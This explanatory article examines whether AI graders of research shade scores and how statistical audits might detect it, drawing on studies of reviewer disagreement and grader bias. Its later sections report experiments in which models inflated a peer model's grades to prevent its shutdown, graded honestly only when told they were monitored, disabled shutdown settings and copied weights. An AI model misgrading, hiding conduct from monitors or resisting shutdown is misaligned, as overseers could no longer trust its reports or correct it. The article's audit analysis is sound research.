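# Subtle score shading by AI graders of research quality, and whether statistical audits can catch it

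## What AI graders of research do and what shading a score means

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that gives a piece of research a numerical score or grade. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or an AI reviewer. It may grade a conference paper, a funding proposal or the write-up of an experiment that another AI system ran, and people use the score to help decide what to publish, fund or continue. Honest experts often disagree about what score a piece of research deserves.

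That disagreement makes it harder to notice when a grader favours some of the research. Shading means deliberately moving scores by amounts small enough that each score remains defensible. An auditor has reason to check any untrusted grader, meaning one whose aims nobody has verified, even without believing that it shades its scores, because deliberate bias can't be ruled out. Reading any one score settles little, because an expert could defend it whether the grader was honest or shading.

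### Where AI models already grade research

The first conference-wide use of AI reviews, a pilot at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did not include scores. When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it ruled out numerical ratings from the models and automated decisions to accept or reject papers. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

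An AI review can influence a decision even if it gives no score. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the responding committee members said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it did not. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers and had another model judge whether the system's reviews caught them. The reviews caught 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of the errors of significance.

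Other projects do ask models for numbers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports an exploratory study in which six OpenAI models scored 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The models used the conference's reviewer guidelines and gave scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Four of the six accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. All six models are now well behind the frontier, so these figures are weak evidence of how lenient a current model would be.

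In benchmarks of research agents, which are AI systems that run experiments and write them up, a model may do all the grading. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Because such problems have no reference answer, the team worked with the scientists to decide what conditions a follow-up must meet, then turned these into rubrics, or lists of specific questions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, answered the questions for all 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because a paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

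GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents. It judged that 11 of its own 15 papers passed the integrity check, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, 4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and none for the remaining six agents. Astra may have done the most honest work of the nine, but leniency toward its own papers could have produced the same ranking. Lee and colleagues averaged four runs of the judge on each question and also analysed its reliability and consistency. The rubrics limit how lenient the judge can be, because it answers specific questions about the paper, the code and the logs rather than judging whether the paper is good science.

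Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI to grade its own research process. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems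 to evaluate AI-generated work. These ratings measure who led the work, not its quality, but the grader has similar discretion. Two careful raters could place the same task at AL3 or AL4, and a slight lean in one direction, repeated over thousands of tasks, would move the headline figure.

### The parts of a score

A simple model separates the things that can push a score up or down:

score = quality + severity + conditional bias + noise

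A paper's quality is the score it deserves. For most research, nobody can observe this directly. One workable definition is the average score a very large panel of competent, honest experts would give. In practice, an auditor compares the grader's score with a reference score, which is a score for the same paper from a more trusted source.

Severity is how strict or lenient the grader is on average, whatever the reason. It shifts every paper's score by the same amount, and in the sums below a positive number means leniency. The models in Verma's study that accepted nearly everything appear to be extremely lenient.

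Conditional bias depends on a feature of the work other than its quality, such as its author or topic. In the model, it is a deviation from the grader's own average, so it averages to zero over all the work graded. Noise is the random part, which changes when the same grader rescores the same paper.

Suppose a grader gives each of 240 papers a score out of 10. It disfavours the topic of 40 of them and is otherwise somewhat lenient. Suppose also that one paper on that topic and one on another topic are of equal quality, and that the noise in their scores happens to be the same.

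| Part of the score | Paper on the disfavoured topic | Equally good paper on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Severity | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Conditional bias | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Noise | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Score | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The 40 papers lose 20 points in total and the other 200 gain 20, so the conditional bias averages to zero. The disfavoured paper scores 6.6, a tenth of a point from its true quality, because the grader's general leniency offsets most of the penalty. An expert who checked that score alone would find it accurate. The harm appears only in comparison with the second paper, which scored 0.6 higher for reasons unrelated to merit.

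Overall bias is the average difference between the grader's scores and the reference scores over all the work graded. If the reference scores are right on average, the overall bias here is +0.4, the same as the severity, and does not reveal the penalty on the 40 papers. Shading has no term of its own in the model. The shift in scores appears in severity when a grader shades everything it grades, and in conditional bias when it shades only some of the work.

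Grading a paper several times and averaging the results reduces the noise. The typical size of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of independent gradings, so four gradings halve it. Averaging does not change severity or conditional bias.

### Flags and scores

Many checks on AI systems have a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic, for instance, runs every action of the research agents on its most-used internal platform through an automated monitor before the action takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint. If it let through a plainly forbidden act, such as deleting another team's data, the log would contain the act, and an investigator could use it to show that the monitor was wrong. One such miss could be enough to start an inquiry. Some questions in the integrity rubrics of *Into the Unknown* work the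 same way. If a grader passes a paper whose results do not trace to the logs, anyone with the paper and the logs can demonstrate the mistake.

A quality score can rarely be proved wrong. If one grader gives a proposal 6 out of 10 and another would have given it 7, both can cite reasons for their scores. A grader trying to undermine good work would stand out if it gave a 2, but not if it gave a 6 where it would otherwise have given a 7, and it could do this again on the next proposal.

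The harm then comes from many small penalties added together. In the invented example, no paper lost more than half a point. On a scale of whole numbers, the same average penalty would mean taking one point off every second paper on the topic, which makes the pattern even harder to see from any one case. Whether such a small shift matters depends on how scores are used to make decisions, especially on how many papers lie close to the cutoff, the score or rank above which work is accepted, funded or continued.

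### Crisp and fuzzy research tasks

How much discretion a grader has depends on the kind of work it grades. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, the evaluation criteria are clear, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

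Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Few people could write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone gets the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

They hold that alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, contains many such tasks. They compare it with capabilities research, which tries to make models more able. A capabilities team trains a model, measures it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats, and the benchmark measures something close to what the team cares about. The equivalent measurement in alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a harmful action that its developers did not intend, but nobody can safely deploy a powerful model to find out. Researchers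 therefore study proxies by running behavioural tests, examining a model's internal workings, or trying a technique on weaker models that pose less risk. Somebody must then judge how far a result on the proxy carries over to the real case, and that judgement is fuzzy. Work that looks crisp also involves judgement calls. In automated red teaming, where one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, a person or an AI system has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happened.

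Bowkis and colleagues also list steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task, since it involves assessing whether individual directions are worth pursuing, as an AI grader of proposals does. They add that most fields can recover from poor judgement because later experiments expose it, whereas in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

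The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not count the fuzzy tasks in the two fields. The difference is one of degree, since a capabilities team also has to decide which ideas deserve a year of work. Still, the argument gives an auditor some guidance on where to look for shading. A grader has little room to shade when it checks proofs but a good deal when it scores the promise of an alignment proposal, where later events may never show that the score was wrong.

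### Other causes of the same pattern

Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that research could go badly wrong without it. Their point applies to graders too, because two groups of papers can receive different scores even when no grader is shading them.

Honest error is the most ordinary cause. Respondents to the AAAI survey reported that the AI reviews misread some equations and tables. If such misreadings are random, they add noise to the scores. But if a grader misreads tables more often than prose, papers full of tables will score lower than they should, which is a conditional bias.

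A grader may also inherit a bias from its training. Developers often train language models against a reward model, which scores their outputs. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. Something similar may explain why the models in Verma's study were lenient. Verma found that they strongly emphasized caring, tolerance and benevolence, and he describes how human annotators' preferences enter a model during training. Inherited bias is consistent and can do as much damage as shading, but unlike shading, it doesn't serve an aim of the grader's.

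Sometimes the cause of shading lies outside the grader. Respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors might write to suit an AI reviewer's preferences at the expense of scientific quality. If a certain style of abstract raises a score by half a point, authors who learn of it will adopt it, and scores will then depend on style. This calls for a different remedy, because an organiser who suspects gaming has to look at what authors are doing.

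In collusion, by contrast, a grader deliberately favours some work, or agrees with other graders, to serve an aim it shares with another AI system. The systems need not communicate, since two copies of one model could have the same aim from the start. This is one reason to pay attention when a model grades papers that the same model wrote. A high score for such a paper is not by itself evidence of collusion, because the paper may be good or the model may have an inherited preference for its own style.

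In the score model, shading, honest error, inherited bias and gaming can all produce the same half-point gap. An analysis of the scores can measure the gap and link it to a feature of the papers, but finding the cause requires other evidence.

### From single scores to many

Can statistics over many scores reveal what no single score can? The reason for hope is that random differences shrink in an average and systematic ones do not. Return to the 240 papers, and suppose that an auditor has a reference score for each. Suppose also that the differences between grader and reference scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. On a single paper a half-point penalty disappears in that scatter. Now let the auditor average the differences over the 40 papers on the disfavoured topic, do the same for the other 200, and subtract one average from the other. The expected gap is 0.6 points.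 Its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is

√(1/40 + 1/200) ≈ 0.17 points

so the gap is about three and a half times what chance would typically give, and an honest grader would very rarely show one so large. The result depends on the auditor having thought to sort the papers by topic. It also depends on the reference scores: if they came from a model with the same dislike of the topic, the gap would shrink towards zero, however many papers the auditor added.

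## How far honest graders disagree about the same research

The invented audit assumed a scatter of 1 point out of 10 between the grader's scores and the reference scores. The real scatter depends on who is grading. For human experts, the clearest measurement comes from a conference where two committees unknowingly reviewed the same papers.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, duplicated a random 10% of submissions. Each copy got its own reviewers and its own area chair, who runs the discussion and recommends a decision. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out.

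The committees split on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. This figure understates their disagreement, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. These accepted 22.7% on average, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would split on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave a similar rate of split decisions, 43 out of 166. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common.

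Afterwards the organisers showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews, and received answers about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent thought the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee was right. Sometimes the committees had disagreed about the value of a contribution. In other cases one had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

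If a grader got a good paper rejected by scoring it slightly low, the rejection would look like one of many honest borderline decisions. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of the copy with better scores. For 50 papers, they answered only that copy's reviews.

### What one reviewer's score has in common with another's

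A committee's average conceals much of the disagreement between its members. Across the duplicated papers, the two committees' average initial scores had a correlation of 0.575, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. If r is the correlation between two individual reviewers, and each committee has k of them, the averages should correlate at

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) uses public reviews to work out that a NeurIPS paper usually had four reviewers that year. With k = 4, the formula gives r ≈ 0.25, so about a quarter of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects something about the paper that other reviewers would also notice.

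Huang estimated the same share for nine years of another machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and got 38% to 58%, depending on the year. These figures are probably too high, because the public scores date from after the reviewers had read one another's comments, which draws scores together. Huang's method predicted that two four-person committees would split 21.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers.

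Scores given before any discussion agree much less. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) found that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. The ratings ran from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Because reviewers share so little of that variation, a single rating typically lies about 0.6 points from the average that a large panel would give. Differences that large on a four-value scale can hide a lot of shading.

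### Three sources of spread among AI graders

Two AI graders may give the same paper different scores because of grading noise, because one grades more harshly overall, or because they disagree about that particular paper. For example, one might give more weight to novelty and the other to thorough experiments.

Separating these sources requires every grader to score every piece of work several times. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters* with 12 models and 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, then had each model score each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. Because these were school essays marked to an official rubric rather than research, the results are a better guide to the relative size of the three sources than to their absolute size.

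Sunkavalli reports each source of variation as a variance, converted here to a standard deviation in points. Grading noise, which people notice when they run a model twice, was the smallest at 43 points. Differences in severity between models had a standard deviation of 64 points, and disagreement about individual essays had one of 59.

Of the 12 models that scored the Portuguese essays, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 points below it. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so an auditor who checked only correlations would miss the largest difference between the graders, which was their average severity. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models'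 averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

AI graders of research differ in severity too. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models score lightly rewritten versions of 504 ICLR papers on a scale of 1 to 10. Average scores ranged from 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. These models are older, and current ones might differ less.

Disagreement about individual papers is the hardest kind to tell apart from shading. In the score model, it belongs with conditional bias. An honest grader already has many preferences, most of which favour no particular author or topic, and a deliberate penalty on one topic would be one more preference among them.

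The written reviews may not help to expose score shading. Guo compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released seven months apart, and found the later one far less willing to accept papers. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, the later version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and the earlier version's listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of the later version's points and 87% of the earlier version's. If this model's judgments were roughly right, two graders can reach opposite verdicts while both make mostly accurate criticisms. Checking that a grader's criticisms are accurate therefore doesn't show that it weighed them fairly.

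### What averaging removes

Running the same grader again and averaging the scores reduces only the noise, so, as Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." In the essay audit, the three sources, together with a small one for essay topic, gave a single score a spread of about 98 points. Averaging three runs of the same model reduces that to 92, and no number of runs gets it below 88.

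Averaging over different models works better, because their differences in severity and preference partly cancel out. With four models scoring each essay once, the spread falls to about 49 points. But averaging does not remove tendencies the models share. Eleven of the 12 were harsher than the human reference, and the average of the whole panel was nearly 90 points below it. Averaging also cannot settle what should count as good research. If half the graders prize novelty and half prize rigour, the average depends on that mix, which was decided by whoever chose the panel.

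An auditor can instead subtract severity by taking work that people have already scored, measuring how far the grader's average score is from theirs, and correcting every later score by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this with 100 essays per model, and the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the correction doesn't change the disagreement about individual essays. The same correction would cancel shading that a grader applied equally to everything, but if the grader shaded only one topic, it would add back only the small amount by which that shading lowered the overall average.

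Graders often give separate sub-scores for qualities such as soundness and clarity, but a general impression of the piece may influence all of them. Researchers on human marking call this the halo effect. An auditor who treated five sub-scores from one reading as independent measurements would overestimate how reliable their average is.

Sunkavalli treats it as an open question whether AI graders show more halo than people do. The planned comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained raters, but the models and the humans graded different essays with different rubrics. When both graded the same essays with the same rubric, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Asking the models for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the effect, with the median correlation between sub-scores falling from 0.31 to 0.16 after allowing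 for essay quality.

### Repeatable graders and the room to shade

Some models score the same paper much more consistently than others. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their six models review 10 papers 10 times each. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores was about half a point out of 10 for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM4.7, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In a larger study from the University of Auckland, Zongrui Yang and colleagues tested exact repeats by running each review of 200 ICLR papers ten times, according to Voss (2026) in *56.5% Score Drift*. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, the scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test, though Voss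 presents the result as a failure of reproducibility. A grader that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass on only about 54% of papers.

Pass-or-fail verdicts built from many questions can be less stable than the individual answers. Lee and colleagues use a strict grading rule for AI-written papers, under which a submission must pass every question under a heading. If a good submission faced 20 questions and the judge repeated each answer 99% of the time, all 20 answers would stay the same in only about 82% of reruns. Their more lenient version lets a submission pass with 90% of the questions.

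Repeatability also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sunkavalli found that temperature produced between 38% and 100% of the grading noise, depending on the model. Setting it to zero changed severity by at most 9 points out of 1000.

In one respect, a grader whose scores vary little from run to run has less room to shade them. Suppose an auditor submits the same paper four times under one author's name and four times under another's, and the grader takes half a point off for the second name. If its scores typically vary by 1 point between runs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 points between the two averages, which is enough to hide the penalty. If they vary by 0.2 points, the typical chance gap would be about 0.14 points, and the auditor could see the penalty.

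However, if a grader always takes half a point off papers on a disfavoured topic, running it again returns the same low scores, which may even reassure the auditor. The test with two names works only because the auditor can change a name without changing the research. A paper's topic can't be changed that way, so the auditor has to compare the grader's scores with somebody else's, and those may differ simply because honest graders disagree about individual papers.

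A grader can be consistent but uninformative, as a model that gave every paper a 7 would be. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models gave inflated scores that were almost the same for accepted and rejected ICLR papers. The gap between accepted and rejected papers in GPT's scores was roughly half the gap in human scores.

### When a new version replaces the grader

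An honest grader's severity can change abruptly when its developer updates the model. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 4.6 placed 62% of 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions on the accept side, and the later Opus 5.5 placed 10% there. Ninety-five papers moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way. Two Google models showed almost the same drop, from 68% to 15% of 60 papers. Rerunning a model on the 22 to 24 papers in Guo's main sample moved between one and five of them across the accept line, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the drop. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap between the two Opus versions.

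The versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model what percentile a paper would reach among all submissions, and the two Opus versions' percentiles for 57 papers correlated at 0.73. When each version accepted the top 30% by its own percentiles, they made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when using their raw ratings.

Updates can make a grader harsher or more lenient. All five version changes in the essay audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain, by between 19 and 133 points out of 1000. Three made the grader harsher and two made it more lenient. Sunkavalli also lost access to one model partway through the study, when its provider withdrew it.

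To an auditor, an unnoticed update to the grader can look like bias against a topic. Nearly all the ratings in Guo's study were a 2 or a 3, so the fall in the Opus accept share amounts to a drop of about half a point in the average rating. Suppose the new version graded 60% of the papers on one topic but only 40% of the rest. The topic would score 0.1 points lower on average even if both versions treated it fairly. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing papers only with others that the same version graded.

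### Noise figures for an audit

The right noise figure depends on which scores an auditor compares. If one grader scores the same paper twice, the scores differ only because of that grader's own noise. If the auditor compares two graders, the scores also differ because of the second grader's noise and the graders' disagreement about individual papers. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the essay audit, two runs of one model differ by about 61 points, and two different models by about 103, even after subtracting each model's average. With the larger spread, an audit needs nearly three times as many essays to detect the same bias.

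We can now roughly check the invented audit's figure of 1 point. A single human rating at ICLR varies by about a fifth of the scale, or nearly 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging four reviewers' ratings reduces that to just under 1 point. A grader with half a point of its own noise raises it to about 1.1, before counting any real difference in judgement between the grader and the reviewers. One point is therefore slightly too low for a reference built from four reviewers, and far too low for a single reviewer. The table gives standard deviations, except in the last two rows, which give the size of a shift. Guo's figures and the spread between the six models' averages are calculated from published results.

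| What varies | Points | Scale | Share of scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer, around a large panel's average | about 0.6 | 1–4 | 20% | Guo |
| One AI grader, repeated on the same research paper | 0.48–1.24 | 1–10 | 5–14% | Macharla Vasu and colleagues |
| Average scores of six AI graders on the same research papers | about 1.7 | 1–10 | 19% | Macharla Vasu and colleagues |
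| One AI grader, repeated on the same essay | 43 | 0–1000 | 4% | Sunkavalli |
| Severity of 12 AI graders of essays | 64 | 0–1000 | 6% | Sunkavalli |
| Disagreement between AI graders about individual essays | 59 | 0–1000 | 6% | Sunkavalli |
| New model version, essays | 19–133 | 0–1000 | 2–13% | Sunkavalli |
| New model version, research papers (Opus 4.6 to 5.5) | about 0.5 | 1–4 | 17% | Guo |

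## Evidence that AI graders mark work up or down for reasons other than its quality

Honest disagreement could explain all the spread between graders described so far. Researchers test whether graders also respond to things unrelated to quality by holding the work fixed and changing one other fact, such as who wrote it or what a low score will lead to. In these experiments, a label naming the author can change scores, including scores of research proposals. Statements about consequences also change verdicts in tests, and some models misgrade another model's work when an honest grade would lead to that model's shutdown. None of the studies documents a grader deliberately shading research scores in real use, alone or with other graders.

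### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's verdicts change when it is told their consequences. They assembled 1,520 answers to prompts from the benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain requests for harmful material, and MT-Bench, which contains general questions for testing answer quality. A quarter of the answers were good, a quarter were refusals and a quarter were openly harmful. The rest had flaws that a judge could overlook. One flawed answer accurately described which household chemicals react dangerously but left out the safety warnings.

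Three models labelled every answer safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The baseline prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added a short note with one consequence: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores. The models made 18,240 judgments in total.

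The notes mostly made the judges more lenient, and their verdicts on flawed answers changed most. Under the baseline prompt, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of the flawed HarmBench answers unsafe. When told in the note to expect deployment to millions of users, it labelled 23.3% of them unsafe, a fall of 9.8 percentage points, or about 15 of the 150 answers. Gupta and colleagues had expected that note to make judges stricter. They present this as the largest effect, but their full results include a 12.5-point fall for DeepSeek-V3 on 80 flawed MT-Bench answers under the same note.

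The leniency is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, 58 of the 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks were softer or unchanged, but the detailed results show 56 (46 softer and 10 unchanged), with 16 stricter. On HarmBench, 30 of the 36 comparisons were softer, while on WildGuard 16 were softer and 13 stricter. The paper also reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, but the averages from its detailed results are 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge and the note. All nine of these averages still show leniency, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

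It's also unclear how much the stakes themselves mattered. The baseline prompt had no extra note, and the threats and the promise moved verdicts in the same direction, so perhaps any note marked as important context would have done the same. A fourth note of similar length about something irrelevant would have helped settle this.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could check that reasoning for signs that the notes had influenced the model. They searched the reasoning behind 4,560 judgments for terms such as "retrain", "shut down" and "consequence", and found none. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but an auditor reading the reasoning for an open admission would probably have found nothing either. The absence of these terms doesn't show that the model was hiding a motive, since a learned habit of leniency would produce the same result.

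All three judges are open-weight models well behind the current frontier, and they gave yes-or-no verdicts on safety rather than scores for research. A verdict changes only when the underlying judgement crosses a threshold, so these results would miss smaller shifts of the kind that could move a research score by half a point out of 10. The experiment shows that some judges are sensitive to consequences, but not how far a research score would move.

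### Protecting another model from shutdown

The judges in that experiment had no connection with the models they were judging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a connection with another model, called the peer, and then a task that threatened the peer. All eight, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the peer without being asked. They put errors in their reports, switched off shutdown settings, behaved differently when unmonitored, or copied the peer's weights (the files that make up a model) to another server.

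Some of the tasks involved grading, and the supplement to a follow-up paper by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes them in full. In one, an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain writes a financial report on a product, which is the peer, and grades it A, B or C. A C leads to shutdown, and the losses in the accounts warrant a C. In another, the agent scores 20 of the peer's answers. Company policy is to shut the peer down if its average is below 80%, and its answers deserve a lower average than that.

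The agent learns about the peer from a memory file, which records how the two treated each other in earlier trust games. A good peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. Potter and colleagues found that models protected even uncooperative peers, but protected cooperative ones more, with rates of up to 99%. That figure is the highest across all the behaviours, including copying weights, so it doesn't measure how often models inflated grades.

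Unlike shaded scores, inflated grades in most of these tasks can also be shown to be wrong. OpenBrain's guidelines reserve a B for products with positive margins, so anyone with the accounts could show that a B for a loss-making product was wrong. The same is true when the agent marks answers to maths and science questions. Only one version gives the grader much discretion, by asking it to score lists of associated words for creativity and diversity. Inflated grades in the other versions are evidence that a model will misreport to protect a peer, but not that it can do so while keeping every score defensible.

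In one test, the agent received the same grading job in two versions. In the first, the company said it would review the agent's decisions and would retrain or replace graders that broke policy. In the second, it said that nobody was monitoring. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models graded accurately in the first version and fudged the scores in the second. If a research grader behaved like this, its scores during an announced audit would not represent its ordinary work.

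An independent team later reran the tests on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. In most scenarios, it also found more protection for cooperative peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also failed to reproduce their published results for Gemini 3 Flash when they reran it with the same setup. A change by the provider may explain this, but nobody outside the company can check.

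The replicators then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI agent. The results therefore fit a general reluctance to harm a colleague better than loyalty among AI systems. Such reluctance would not be collusion, but it could still bias a grader that was told a low score would end a researcher's funding.

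Other variations gave less regular results. In one family of Qwen models, larger versions protected peers less, though the decline was not steady. Asking for more reasoning raised the rate of peer protection for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, another model that classified the transcripts nearly always labeled its written reasoning as acknowledging the conflict and justifying the choice. The reasoning revealed much more here than in the test of stakes, so reading a grader's reasoning may catch some deliberate misgrading even if it misses unacknowledged leniency.

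A more basic objection is that the models may have been role-playing. The scenario includes a trusted partner, an impending shutdown and a tool that could prevent it, and a model trained on many stories may continue this one in the expected way. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned peer preservation. That rules out an explicit instruction, but the scenario could still have suggested the behavior. The system prompt also included an instruction to read the agent's memory, which contained its history with the peer.

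The follow-up work, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, addresses several of these concerns with variations that use real companies' names, replace the trust games with ordinary chat, tell the agent explicitly to comply, or drop the part of the prompt that urges it to plan and act without asking permission. It also reports that the behaviour recurred inside Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools used for real programming work. Even so, a grader of anonymous papers would rarely come across a trust score for the system that wrote them. An inflated grade can do harm even if the model is role-playing, but role-play makes the rates from these scenarios a poor guide to ordinary grading.

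Models also differ in how they respond. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions, including decisions about their own shutdown. When the scenario included a peer, self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models' behaviour ranged from overriding the decision to refusing the task to complying fully. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

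### Preference for one's own work

In the OpenBrain scenarios, the agent and its peer normally ran on the same model. Research graders are often in a milder version of this situation, as when GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers for *Into the Unknown*. Earlier studies reported that language models tend to prefer their own writing, but recent work suggests that much of this reported preference came from how researchers measured it.

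The usual test asks a model to choose between two answers, one of them its own, and counts how often it picks its own when the other is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the model's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured the difference:

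excess self-preference = rate of choosing its own inferior answer − rate of choosing another model's inferior answer

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers over better ones 62% of the time. In the control, it chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, a difference of about 19 percentage points. GPT-4, however, chose its own weaker news summaries less often than other models' weaker summaries. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

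The control removed almost all the measured bias in mathematics but only about two-thirds of it in a test of truthfulness, where the reference verdicts came from other models. Larger models tended to show more of the remaining bias. Most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested were small or old by current standards, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

Rewriting the text does not reliably remove the bias either. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced models' preference for their own answers, but making the two answers more alike in style brought the preference back. The paper concludes that a model can recognise its own work from its meaning as well as its wording.

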